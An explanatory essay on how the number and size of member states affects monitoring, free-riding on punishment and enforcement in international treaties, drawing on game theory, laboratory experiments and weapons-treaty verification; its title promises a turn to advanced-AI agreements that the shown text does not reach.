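# Membership size and enforcement in international agreements: monitoring, free-riding on punishment, and what follows for agreements on advanced AI

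## How agreements between states are enforced, and whether punishment matters

An international agreement is a set of promises that states make to one another, usually in a written treaty. A state that joins becomes a member and takes on legal duties. Within a country, courts and police enforce contracts, and a party that breaks one can expect a penalty. Between states, the International Court of Justice can press a state to meet its obligations, but no institution can intervene for the good of all and compel it to do so, as Barrett (2000) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

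Members of an international agreement have to enforce it on each other. When one member fails to do what the agreement requires, the others have to notice the breach and punish it severely enough to outweigh what the member gained. A long-standing claim in political science and economics holds that they do this less well as membership grows, because breaches become harder to spot, each member would rather leave the punishing to others, and threats that would also hurt the punishers stop being credible. If the claim is right, five states can hold each other to stricter promises than 150 can. This matters when deciding which states to invite into a new treaty, including the proposed agreements on advanced AI.

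### What members can do to each other

The simplest tool is reciprocity, where each member keeps the rules as long as the others do and answers a breach in kind. Trade agreements work largely this way. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange promises not to put up particular barriers, and a member that thinks another has broken its promise can bring a claim through the WTO's dispute settlement system. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, an article on drug-resistant infections that compares how other treaties hold states to account, explains that this litigation gets its force from the underlying exchange of concessions.

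Members can also withhold benefits that the agreement provides, such as money or market access, and in extreme cases expel the offender. They can also impose sanctions outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did not specify a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the other parties signalled that they would restrict trade with it. Barrett describes this threat as more implicit than explicit, but says that it worked. Someone who read only the treaty's text would not have known about it.

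Some agreements have almost no enforcement. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization* gave every agreement behind southern Africa's cross-border conservation areas the lowest mark for enforcement at the regional level. A government with a grievance can do little except leave. Reciprocity doesn't work for human rights treaties, because no government will answer torture in a neighbouring country by torturing its own citizens. These treaties rely on reports, monitoring and individual complaints instead. Disarmament treaties rely on verification, the collection and checking of evidence on whether members keep the rules, because every state has a stake in whether each of the others complies.

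### The prisoner's dilemma, with two players and with many

The standard explanation for why a promise that benefits everyone still needs enforcement is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) describes the usual version ("anarchy" means only that there is no central authority). The police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence. If one talks, that prisoner goes free and the silent one gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate one. Each prisoner does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. For two states that have promised to cut tariffs, keeping the promise is like staying silent, and breaking it, which game theorists call defection, is like talking.

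If the two expect to meet repeatedly, however, each can make its behaviour tomorrow depend on what the other does today. The simplest way is to copy the other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Each then has to weigh the gain from one breach against the cooperation it would destroy later. For this to work, Oye argues, governments have to care enough about the future, and a leader in a final term may not. They also have to be able to tell a breach from compliance, which is easy for prisoners but hard with, say, hidden export subsidies. And they need enough control over their own ministries and industries to respond in kind.

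Not every agreement gives states a reason to cheat. Oye repeats a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees states cooperating should first suspect that none of them had anything to gain by cheating, before asking how they overcame the temptation.

Most of the treaties at issue here have many members, and many of them produce a public good. This is a benefit, such as an intact ozone layer, that no member can keep another from enjoying, even one that contributed nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten states can take a measure that costs it 3 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten act, each receives 10 and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. A state that stops acting still receives 9 and spends nothing, so it ends up 2 better off, while each of the other nine loses 1. Every state has the same incentive to stop, but if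 they all do, each ends up with 0. This is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, and enjoying the benefit while leaving its cost to others is called free-riding.

Repetition can sustain cooperation here too, at least in theory. Suppose the ten agree that if anyone breaches, all of them will stop acting permanently. A state considering cheating must then compare getting 9 once and nothing afterwards with getting 7 in every round. Even a state that values next year's benefits at only a quarter of this year's should comply. With a hundred states, the choice is between 99 once and 97 in every round, and a state should comply even if it values next year's benefits at a fortieth of this year's. In this example, members of the larger group need less patience because each would lose more if cooperation collapsed.

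The example is one case of a general result called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough and expect to keep meeting, they can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could ensure on its own. The theorem sets no limit on the number of players, which seems to contradict the claim that enforcement weakens as the number grows.

The example, however, assumes that every state sees the breach at once and joins in the punishment. It also assumes that ninety-nine states will give up a benefit worth 96 a round to each of them, which they could keep by ignoring the breach, to punish one state whose breach cost them 1. Barrett objects to this last assumption because real parties can renegotiate. Anyone who believes that larger numbers weaken enforcement has to show that these assumptions fail, and that they fail more badly in larger groups.

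### The case against large numbers

Oye argued in 1985 that cooperation gets harder as the number of states grows, and gave several reasons. One is that states have to find out where their interests overlap and then coordinate, and both get harder with every additional party. In the Cuban missile crisis two governments had to avoid a war, whereas in 1914 it was hard even to tell which actors mattered and what each of them wanted. The extra effort reduces the gain from cooperating. Having more parties also makes it harder to predict what the others will do.

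A larger group is also more likely to include a state that barely values the future, is too weak at home to detect and react to a breach, cannot tell cooperation from defection, or is not very rational. As an illustration (the calculation is not Oye's), if each state independently has a 2% chance of being unreliable in some such way, a group of five has about a 10% chance of containing at least one unreliable state, and a group of a hundred has about an 87% chance. Whether one unreliable member does harm depends on the agreement. Oye's example is the spread of nuclear weapons, where pessimists fear that deterrence will break down as more countries acquire them.

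Larger numbers affect enforcement most directly by making retaliation harder to target. Between two players, tit-for-tat punishes only the one who defected. Oye imagines a prisoner's dilemma with 20 prisoners instead of 2, in which any one confession can convict them all on the major charge. A prisoner who answers a confession by confessing in the next round punishes the culprit and the eighteen others who kept quiet. Those eighteen may respond in turn, and the punishment then spreads defection instead of containing it. Under the alliances of 1914, retaliating against one member meant retaliating against its whole alliance.

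In the closing essay of the same 1985 symposium, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that reciprocity works only if members can identify a defector, aim their retaliation at it, and have enough reason of their own to retaliate. They added that these conditions tend to be harder to meet with many actors.

Oye thought that large groups could still cooperate, because states can build institutions that define breaches in advance and punish selectively. His example is CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries agreed on a list of goods not to sell to the Soviet Union. Because of the list, nobody had to retaliate over a sale that fell outside it. But building such an institution itself takes a good deal of cooperation.

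The claim rests on several premises, each of which could fail independently. It assumes that agreements need punishment, that additional members make breaches harder to detect, and that members leave punishment to one another, more so in larger groups. This last behavior is called second-order free-riding, in which a member keeps the rules but doesn't help punish those who break them. The claim also assumes that a large membership would not carry out the threats available to it. Finally, it assumes that the meaning of "large" is settled, though a treaty may have 190 signatories of which only a handful could do what it forbids.

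### Do agreements need punishment at all?

If states mostly keep their agreements without being threatened with punishment, it hardly matters that large groups are bad at threatening it. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued something close to this in *On Compliance*. They concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and they know of no evidence for the lawyer Louis Henkin's famous remark that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all the time. It is unclear, for example, how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but never violated its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The opposite view, that states comply only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes treat both views as working assumptions and ask which is more useful for improving compliance. They choose the assumption that states have a general propensity to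 comply.

They find it plausible because of how governments work. Officials don't have time to recalculate costs and benefits at every turn, so they follow the existing rule. An official who advocates outright violation has to make a strong case to the rest of the bureaucracy. States also negotiate the treaties they sign, often after long bargaining among their own ministries, so the text already partly reflects their interests. States seldom use sanctions, which are costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

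Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, summarise the view of what they call the "managerial" school, in which Chayes and Chayes are the central figures. The school holds that most breaches are not deliberate. They happen because treaty language is ambiguous, some governments lack the capacity to do what they promised, and social or economic changes make compliance harder. The school therefore recommends better ways to resolve disputes, money and technical help, and more transparency, since punishment would not address these causes. It also has a practical objection to punishment, which Downs and colleagues quote from Ronald Mitchell. Members who retaliate by not complying cannot aim the harm at the violator, so it falls on those who have kept the rules. Oye's worry about the twenty prisoners is almost the same. The managerial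 school and the pessimists about numbers agree that punishment in a large group is clumsy, but they disagree about whether it is needed.

Downs and colleagues accept the finding that compliance is high, but argue that it may only show that the treaties in question required little. They describe a hypothetical school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals by three quarters, finds no more wrong notes at the next concerts than in a district that kept its budget, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to violate constantly.

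One needs to know an agreement's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Chayes and Chayes themselves give a good example, in a footnote, of why compliance alone is a poor guide. Members of the whaling convention complied fully with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

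Downs and colleagues then use a model of two states to show how the depth of a treaty affects the punishment needed to enforce it. Without a treaty, each state sets a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty commits both to the same cut. Deeper cuts benefit both states more, but the gain from cheating rises faster. The only punishment is a return to the old tariffs for some number of periods, and both states discount the future at 5 percent a period. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and if the cut is more than 37.19 percent, a state would cheat even if the punishment lasted forever.

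The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, and a model cannot show that real treaties are shallow. Downs and colleagues base that claim on their reading of the record, and they admit that any estimate of depth is crude because it requires guessing what states would have done without the treaty. The model does show that the managerial school's evidence is consistent with two explanations. States might comply with demanding treaties even without enforcement, or they might not sign such treaties because they know they would not comply without it. Counting breaches of existing treaties cannot distinguish between these explanations.

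*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply in a parallel dispute over how to estimate treaty effects, sensibly points out that a treaty can both screen out states unlikely to comply and constrain those that join. The selection argument, that states sign only what they would have done anyway, therefore does not show that treaties have no effect. Barrett criticizes both camps for neglecting participation, the decision to join and stay in.

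### Evidence across many treaties

Neither side in the 1990s had data that covered many treaties at once. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published such data in 2022 in "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman describes the work in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that tried to measure a treaty's effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to be pooled, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

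Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. A few results were the opposite of what was intended. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, was associated with less.

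The team also compared treaties by the mechanisms written into them. In their brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that outside trade and finance, only one design choice, an enforcement mechanism such as financial sanctions or expulsion, correlated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is awkward for the managerial school, which particularly emphasizes transparency and holds that the likelihood of discovery deters violations even when no sanction follows.

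Trade and finance treaties, however, were the most successful, and they worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This result is consistent with punishment mattering a great deal or hardly at all, because the review compared what treaties provide for rather than what members do. Trade is the field where members can most easily punish each other without a clause that tells them to, by withdrawing a concession. By the review's standard, even the pressure on Russia over the Montreal Protocol would not count as enforcement.

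The finding on enforcement is a correlation among studies that are themselves mostly observational, so it may reflect selection. Governments that agree to write sanctions into a treaty may be the ones that already meant to keep it. Chilton and Posner (2018) also warn in *Treaties and Human Rights* that when ratifications and the outcome of interest both drift over the decades, a researcher can mistake the drift for an effect of the treaty. That error makes treaties look better than they are, so it could inflate the results of those that did well, but it cannot explain why so many showed no effect. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted everything to Z-statistics, which express an estimate in units of its own uncertainty. A high value can therefore mean a large effect or just a large sample. The team also excluded every treaty between only two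 countries, including the bilateral arms control agreements of the Cold War.

The timing of treaties' effects is also hard to explain by fear of punishment alone. Studies that measured effects from signature found the largest ones, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. If governments were responding to the threat of legal sanctions, the effect should appear once the sanctions become available. Hoffman and Poirier take the pattern as a sign that the negotiation itself, with its publicity and its contact between officials, produces much of the effect. Chayes and Chayes had made a similar argument about how states come to see their interests. The pattern might also mean that governments ready to change course do so at about the time they sign, and would have done so anyway.

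On balance, the first premise holds in a narrower form. A treaty that writes down what its members would do anyway can include 190 states without an enforcement problem, and many existing treaties may be of this type. When a treaty requires a sacrifice and a member could gain by cheating, theory gives a clear reason to expect the treaty to need a threat of punishment, and there is some rather weak statistical support for this. The claim about numbers applies only to treaties of this second kind.

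The review also found that treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have smaller effects, a relationship that Poirier and Hoffman call "suggestive". Poirier says that treaties with fewer than about five countries did better. The team had already planned to look at the number of countries party to a treaty in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. Poirier and Hoffman's explanation is that when many governments must reach consensus, they water the text down until all of them can accept it, which has nothing to do with detection or punishment. Large treaties would then have weak obligations that members find easy to keep, so there would be few breaches to punish. The pattern has exceptions, such as the WTO, which has more than 160 members and is among the forums whose treaties had measurable effects.

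## What counts as the size of a membership

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. More than 120 states have joined it, but when it opened for signature only three of them, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, had tested a nuclear weapon and were able to breach the treaty. France had also tested one but stayed out. A breach could have harmed people in almost every country, including well over a hundred members, because fallout from atmospheric tests travels around the world. Any member could have protested or cut off trade in response, but only the two or three nuclear powers that had not breached the treaty could have replied in kind by testing again.

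These numbers matter for different parts of the claim about enforcement. The work of monitoring depends mainly on how many states could commit the breach, so a new member without a bomb adds almost nothing to it. The risk of including an unreliable state also depends mainly on that number. With the 2% chance per state assumed earlier, the risk is about 91% for a group of 120 but about 6% for the three that could test a bomb. The temptation to leave punishment to others arises instead among states that care about the breach and could act against it.

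The pattern is different for tariffs. Any WTO member could raise a forbidden tariff, but the harm might fall on one or two exporters, and only a country that buys a lot from the offender can retaliate effectively.

### The smallest group that can act

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson classified groups by their members' incentives to provide a public good. In a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay the whole cost itself if necessary. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but there are few enough members to notice whether another is doing its share. Such a group may provide the good, but only with some coordination. A latent group has so many members that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts when a member stops contributing. Olson expected such a group to provide nothing unless it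 could reward or punish members individually.

Punishing a breach is often a public good too, so the categories apply to enforcement. A state that loses enough from a breach may punish it alone, however many other members there are. Olson also noted that a group can make its members' behaviour more noticeable by publicising who has contributed. Good verification could in this way give a large membership some of the advantages of a small one.

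A more exact measure is the smallest number of members who gain by cooperating together, even if no one else does. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, calls this number k. In the earlier example of ten states, a state that acts loses 3 and gives every state, itself included, 1. Three states acting together only break even, but four gain 1 each, so k is 4. The six that stay out do better still, since they receive 4 and lose nothing. With a hundred states, k would still be 4. Schelling's definition assumes identical players and a k greater than 1, but Olson's privileged group is in effect the case where k is 1.

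In other situations k does depend on the number of outsiders. Schelling contrasts two problems that whalers might have. To build a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, however many others use the light for free. But if they want to limit the catch, enough unrestrained whalers can take so many whales that the rest gain nothing by holding back, however many of them do so. In another of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to operate only a third of the time, they put 30 ships in the harbour, the other ten add 10, and the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, all of them would have to take part. A treaty that restricts an activity may resemble the lighthouse or the harbour, depending on whether outsiders can undo what the members achieve.

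A coalition can also be too large to attract the remaining states. If eight of the ten states in the earlier example act regardless, the two outsiders get 8 each by staying out but only 7 each if both join. But a small coalition may sometimes lead everyone else to act. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives conditions under which a group's investment in managing a shared risk tips all the others into the better outcome, and characterises the smallest such group.

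International relations scholars had a similar argument over whether cooperation needs one dominant state, or hegemon. Charles Kindleberger thought that a stable world economy required exactly one stabilizer. Keohane (1982) explains in *The demand for international regimes* that this is mainly because actors that are large relative to the whole group have more incentive to provide collective goods and to organise others to provide them. This argument applies Olson's idea of a privileged group on a world scale.

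In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objected that the theory assumes states cannot act collectively. If two or three large states can together do what the hegemon did alone, its decline need not end cooperation. His simple formal models showed that the decline might even produce a better outcome for the group and a better distribution of the benefits. A later study, *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, proposes the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, as such a collective stabilizer. Snidal's models establish only that a few states could replace a hegemon. Whether they do depends on their ability to keep each other contributing.

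### An effective number of members

Neither the headcount nor k describes how unevenly a stake is spread over the whole membership. For this, economists use the Herfindahl index, which they developed to measure how concentrated a market is. To calculate it, one takes each member's share of whatever matters, squares it, and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The inverse, 1/H, is an effective number of actors, meaning the number of equal members that would give the same concentration. If twenty members each have 5% of the stake, H is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, so the effective number is 20. If one member has 60% and the other nineteen share the rest equally, the large member contributes 0.36 to H and the others together contribute only about 0.008, so the effective number is about 2.7. If another hundred small states joined and the 40% were divided equally among 119, it would rise only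 to about 2.8.

The effective number of members depends on what is being shared. Shares of the capacity to commit a breach, of the harm from a breach (which researchers have used for trade disputes), and of the means to punish one can give three different numbers for the same treaty. Groups with similar effective numbers may also differ in ways that matter for enforcement. Three equal members have an effective number of 3, close to the 2.7 of the group with one giant, but the giant may be willing to act alone, while each of the three equals may need at least one of the others.

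### When one state is much larger than the rest

In the model in *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008), having one very large member often does not make an agreement easy to enforce, even if that member has the most to lose from a breach.

In the model, a leading state and a number of smaller ones play a repeated game. In each round the leader names a coalition and a level of effort, a, that every member must make. A member of size w that makes this effort adds w·aᵇ to a public good and loses aᶜ from its own payoff. Because b is below 1 and c is above 1, each extra unit of effort adds less to the public good and takes more from the member's payoff than the one before. No state, including the leader, is large enough to profit from contributing alone, so the group is not privileged in Olson's sense. If a member shirks, the whole coalition stops contributing for T rounds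 and then resumes.

For this to work, each member has to prefer contributing to shirking. Contributing is equally burdensome for every member, but a small state adds little to the public good, so it loses little of it by shirking. The more the leader demands, the larger a state has to be for compliance to be in its interest. This creates a trade-off between how many states an agreement can include and how much it can demand of them.

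The leader must also be willing to carry out the threat. When a member shirks, the leader could drop it from the coalition and carry on with the others. It will prefer the shutdown only if losing that member's contribution for good would be worse than losing everyone's for T rounds. Stone and colleagues express this as

w·aᵇ ≥ (1 − δᵀ)·π

where π is the leader's payoff per round under full cooperation and δ is the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.99 and the shutdown lasts two rounds, the member's contribution has to be worth at least about 2% of the leader's payoff. A state below that threshold can shirk safely, because the leader would not stop everything over so small a loss. A larger leader also gets more out of its own contribution, so a shutdown costs it more and fewer of its threats are credible.

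With these values, the distribution of sizes matters in the model even when the number of states stays the same. A leader of size 0.86 facing five states of sizes 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85 does slightly better by leaving out the smallest, which lets it raise its demand from 13.89 to 14.98. If the five states instead have sizes 0.12, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, which add up to the same total, the leader includes them all and can still demand 14.88.

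Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of such systems. In systems with 18 states, most of them small, making the leader larger raised the effort it demanded from 1.80 to 2.86 and shrank the coalition from 44% to 32% of the other states' combined size. In systems with 10 states of more even sizes, the effort demanded rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the coalition shrank from 62% to 54%. In both, the larger leader got a deeper agreement with narrower participation. The results for participation fit Snidal's argument that cooperation may improve as a hegemon declines.

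Foreign aid is their real-world example. Early in the Cold War, the United States gave aid almost alone. It could credibly make its contributions depend on its allies' contributions only once their economies had grown large relative to its own.

The leader can escape the problem if it can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefits. In the model, every state then contributes, and a larger leader is more likely to find exclusion worthwhile. The leader can also fund an institution that shortens the time before a shirker faces punishment, which makes the agreement both broader and deeper. The United States after 1945 fits awkwardly, because it was enormously powerful yet favoured open, multilateral arrangements. Stone and colleagues suggest that it needed its allies' economies to be strong against the Soviet Union, so discrimination would have done too much damage to its own interests. This explanation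 is plausible, but they fitted it to a case they already knew.

The narrow coalitions also depend on the assumption that every member must make the same effort. Stone and colleagues concede in a note that this is "not an innocent assumption", but defend it on the ground that most treaties set contributions by a general formula. If the leader could set a separate quota for each country, the best equilibrium would include everyone. A treaty that requires less of small states could therefore keep more of them than the model predicts, though its negotiators would have to agree on which states count as small.

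### What happened when one player had more at stake

Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested Olson's privileged groups in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. They put 81 participants into groups of three, which stayed together for ten rounds. In each round everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. In a normal group, each token in the pool paid every member half a token, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In a privileged group, one member received one and a half tokens instead, so that member gained by contributing everything, whatever the others did. That member received 60% of the benefit from the pool, so the group of three had an effective number of about 2.3.

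In some groups, players could also punish each other. After seeing what the others had contributed, each player could spend up to ten tokens to reduce another's earnings by three tokens for each token spent.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal groups, average total contribution (out of 60) | 12.63 | 47.19 |
| Privileged groups, average total contribution (out of 60) | 26.04 | 37.08 |

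Without punishment, the privileged groups contributed about twice as much as the normal groups, but this advantage disappeared when punishment was possible. Their average was then lower than that of the normal groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the experiment does not show that having a high-stake member made a group worse overall. However, when punishment was possible, low-stake members contributed 9.32 tokens each in privileged groups and 15.73 in normal ones, a statistically significant difference.

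The high-stake members spent slightly more on punishment than the others did, though the difference was not significant. But how much they punished a player depended little on whether that player had contributed more or less than the others, except that they punished less when everyone contributed in full. The low-stake players also responded less to punishment. After being punished, a player who had contributed nothing raised their contribution by about half as much in a privileged group as in a normal one. Reuben and Riedl suggest that the low-stake players may not have felt they deserved punishment, since the person punishing them profited most from their contributions.

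If states react similarly, having one member with a strong interest in enforcement may settle who will punish without producing much compliance. The evidence for this is thin. Each condition had only six to eight groups, and the high-stake player had more to gain than the others but no more power to punish. A dominant state usually has more to gain and more power to punish, and might impose penalties too heavy for other states to ignore.

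With punishment, the high-stake players' earnings rose from 42.01 to 52.38 tokens a round, although this was only marginally significant, while those of the low-stake players in the same groups fell from 28.51 to 24.18. Participants could not leave their group, but states in the low-stake position could refuse to join such an agreement or withdraw from it.

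## Detecting a breach among many members

The players in Reuben and Riedl's experiment knew exactly what each of the others had contributed, but governments rarely know this much about each other. Governments, or inspectors acting for them, have to observe that something has happened, decide whether the agreement forbids it, identify which member did it, and convince enough of the other members. Adding members makes some of these steps harder and leaves others almost unchanged.

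Detecting one breach of the Montreal Protocol and tracing much of it to one country took years. The protocol banned the production of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam, from 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported, from air samples taken at remote stations, that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, which the protocol allows, so they had to check whether leaks could explain the rise before concluding that someone was probably making the gas again. They could say only that the source was probably in eastern Asia. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China. China's government disputed the scale of the problem but acted against illegal producers, and by 2019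 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

The protocol has nearly 200 parties, but the gas would have been no easier to measure with only twenty. A larger membership mainly increases the number of possible violators. The researchers could narrow these down because two stations happened to be downwind of the source, but much of the world has no such stations.

### Spreading inspections over more members

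When a breach leaves no trace outside the country, inspectors have to go there to find it. Suppose an agreement pays for 60 inspections a year and divides them equally among its members. Each member gets 12 a year if there are 5 members, but only about one every three years if there are 190. Suppose also that each member has a single site, that a breach goes on all year, and that one inspection has a 30% chance of uncovering it. The chance of finding a breach within the year is then 98.6% in the group of five and about 9.5% in the group of 190, where a breach has about an even chance of going undetected for seven years.

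The prospect of a penalty deters a member if

p × F > g

where p is the chance of detection, F is what the penalty costs the member, and g is what it gains from the breach, which it keeps even if caught. In the small group, F has to be only slightly larger than g. In the large group it has to be more than ten times larger. Members could in principle make up for poor detection with heavier penalties, but these often cost the punishers more as well.

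Inspections also have to be unpredictable, since a member that knows its next inspection is three years away can breach safely until then. Game theorists have studied inspection games since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed how best to use a small quota of arms control inspections. In a simple version, the inspector and the member choose at the same time. If the member always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and the member would then gain by breaching. In equilibrium, both therefore act at random. The inspector inspects just often enough to make the expected penalty, p × F, equal to the gain from a breach, g, and the member breaches just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections and leaves breaches as common as before.

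But if the inspector can commit in advance to inspecting slightly more often than that, the member does best to comply. A permanent inspectorate with its own budget and fixed rules comes closer to such a commitment than governments that decide case by case whether to inspect.

### False alarms

Monitors also sometimes flag compliant members by mistake. If each compliant member has an independent 2% chance of being wrongly flagged each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10% with 5 members and 98% with 190. The larger group would average nearly four false alarms a year.

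How much false alarms matter depends on how many members are actually in breach. Suppose exactly one member is in breach, whatever the group's size, and the monitors have a 90% chance of flagging it. About 92% of flags would be correct in the group of five, but only about 19% in the group of 190. If the same share of members were in breach in each group, flags would be equally reliable in both. False alarms therefore become a problem when membership grows faster than the number of states with the means and motive to cheat. In that case, though, members can often dismiss a flag against a state that could not have committed the breach.

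Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but lets more breaches go undetected. Suppose the evidence against each member is a score that averages 0 for a compliant member and 3 for one in breach, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A threshold of about 2.05 gives each compliant member a 2% chance of a false alarm each year and catches 83% of breaches. To reduce the yearly chance of any false alarm among 190 compliant members to 10%, monitors would have to raise the threshold to nearly 3.3, which would catch only about 40% of breaches.

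False alarms also weaken deterrence directly. A member that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating, so the deterrence condition becomes (p − q) × F > g, where q is the chance that the others punish a compliant member.

### When members can see only the total

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a cartel whose firms have agreed to restrict their output. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak. Green and Porter showed that the firms can still cooperate if they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all produce more for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreed output. Cheating makes such a price war more likely, and if the war is costly enough, no firm cheats. Every price war is then the result of weak demand.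 The firms know this but must still carry out the punishment, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. The punishment falls on all of them, as it does on Oye's twenty prisoners.

Group size can affect how easily a single member's breach can be detected from the total. Suppose each member's emissions vary independently from year to year, for innocent reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a breach adds 3 units. The members set the total that triggers punishment so that innocent variation alone reaches it in 5% of years. A breach raises that chance to 38% with 5 members, but only to about 8% with 190, because the combined innocent variation is much larger relative to the breach. Since a breach increases the chance of punishment by about twelve times less in the larger group, the punishment would have to hurt about twelve times as much to deter it. But if the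 noise comes from the measuring instruments and does not grow with the membership, a breach of a given size is equally easy to detect in both groups.

*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), by Duell, Mengel and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of four stayed together for 50 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 20 tokens or contribute them all, which gave every member of the group 10 tokens. Everyone learned how many had contributed, but the signal about each individual was right only 60% of the time. If exactly one of a player's three partners had failed to contribute, and each was equally likely to be responsible, signals pointing to only one of them would identify the right person just 53% of the time.

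In one version, players could pay 5 tokens to take 15 from another player after seeing the signals. In the last ten rounds they contributed only about 29% of the time, no more often than groups without punishment. In another version, each player chose before the round whether to bind the group to a rule that took 20 tokens from everyone if anyone failed to contribute. The computer then applied one randomly chosen player's decision. Contributions averaged about 66%, and in groups where the rule was in force they reached 94% in the last round.

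Groups that adopted the rule might have been more cooperative to begin with. But Duell and colleagues chose at random whose vote counted, so they could compare groups that had the same number of votes for the rule, with and without the rule in force. Having it in force raised contributions significantly in groups where two or three of the four members had voted for it, but not where only one had.

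The deterrence condition helps explain the result. A player who keeps the 20 tokens gives up a return of 10, for a net gain of 10, but loses 20 under the collective rule. If three players instead commit to punishing individuals based on their own signals, each has a 60% chance of punishing a free-rider and a 40% chance of punishing a contributor. Free-riding then raises the expected loss by only 3 × 0.2 × 15 = 9 tokens, one token less than the gain. When Duell and colleagues let players make such individual commitments, contributions rose to about 50%, but so much of the punishment fell on contributors that average earnings did not improve. *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017) likewise describes a sharp rise in misdirected punishment and a fall in cooperation under imperfect monitoring.

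All of Duell and colleagues' groups had four members, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about size. The version that succeeded also relied on a computer to carry out the punishment automatically. When players decided on collective punishment only after seeing the total, they contributed about 30% of the time, so knowing that somebody had cheated was not enough. Treaty members, too, usually have to decide on punishment after a breach, with nothing to carry it out automatically.

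### Four treaties of about the same size

Four agreements on weapons of mass destruction each cover roughly 190 states, but they differ greatly in how well members can detect a breach. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but the Biological Weapons Convention has none. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, relies mainly on a network of sensors that already operates, although the treaty has not entered into force.

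| Subject | Routine monitoring | What happens when members suspect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Inspections, cameras, seals, samples and satellite images | The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, and its 35-member board can insist on one |
| Chemical weapons | Inspections of declared sites and chemical plants | Any member can demand a challenge inspection, unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it |
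| Biological weapons | Yearly declarations that no inspectorate checks | A member can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Nuclear tests | A planned 337 sensor stations and laboratories around the world | Once the treaty is in force, 30 of 51 council members will have to approve an on-site inspection |

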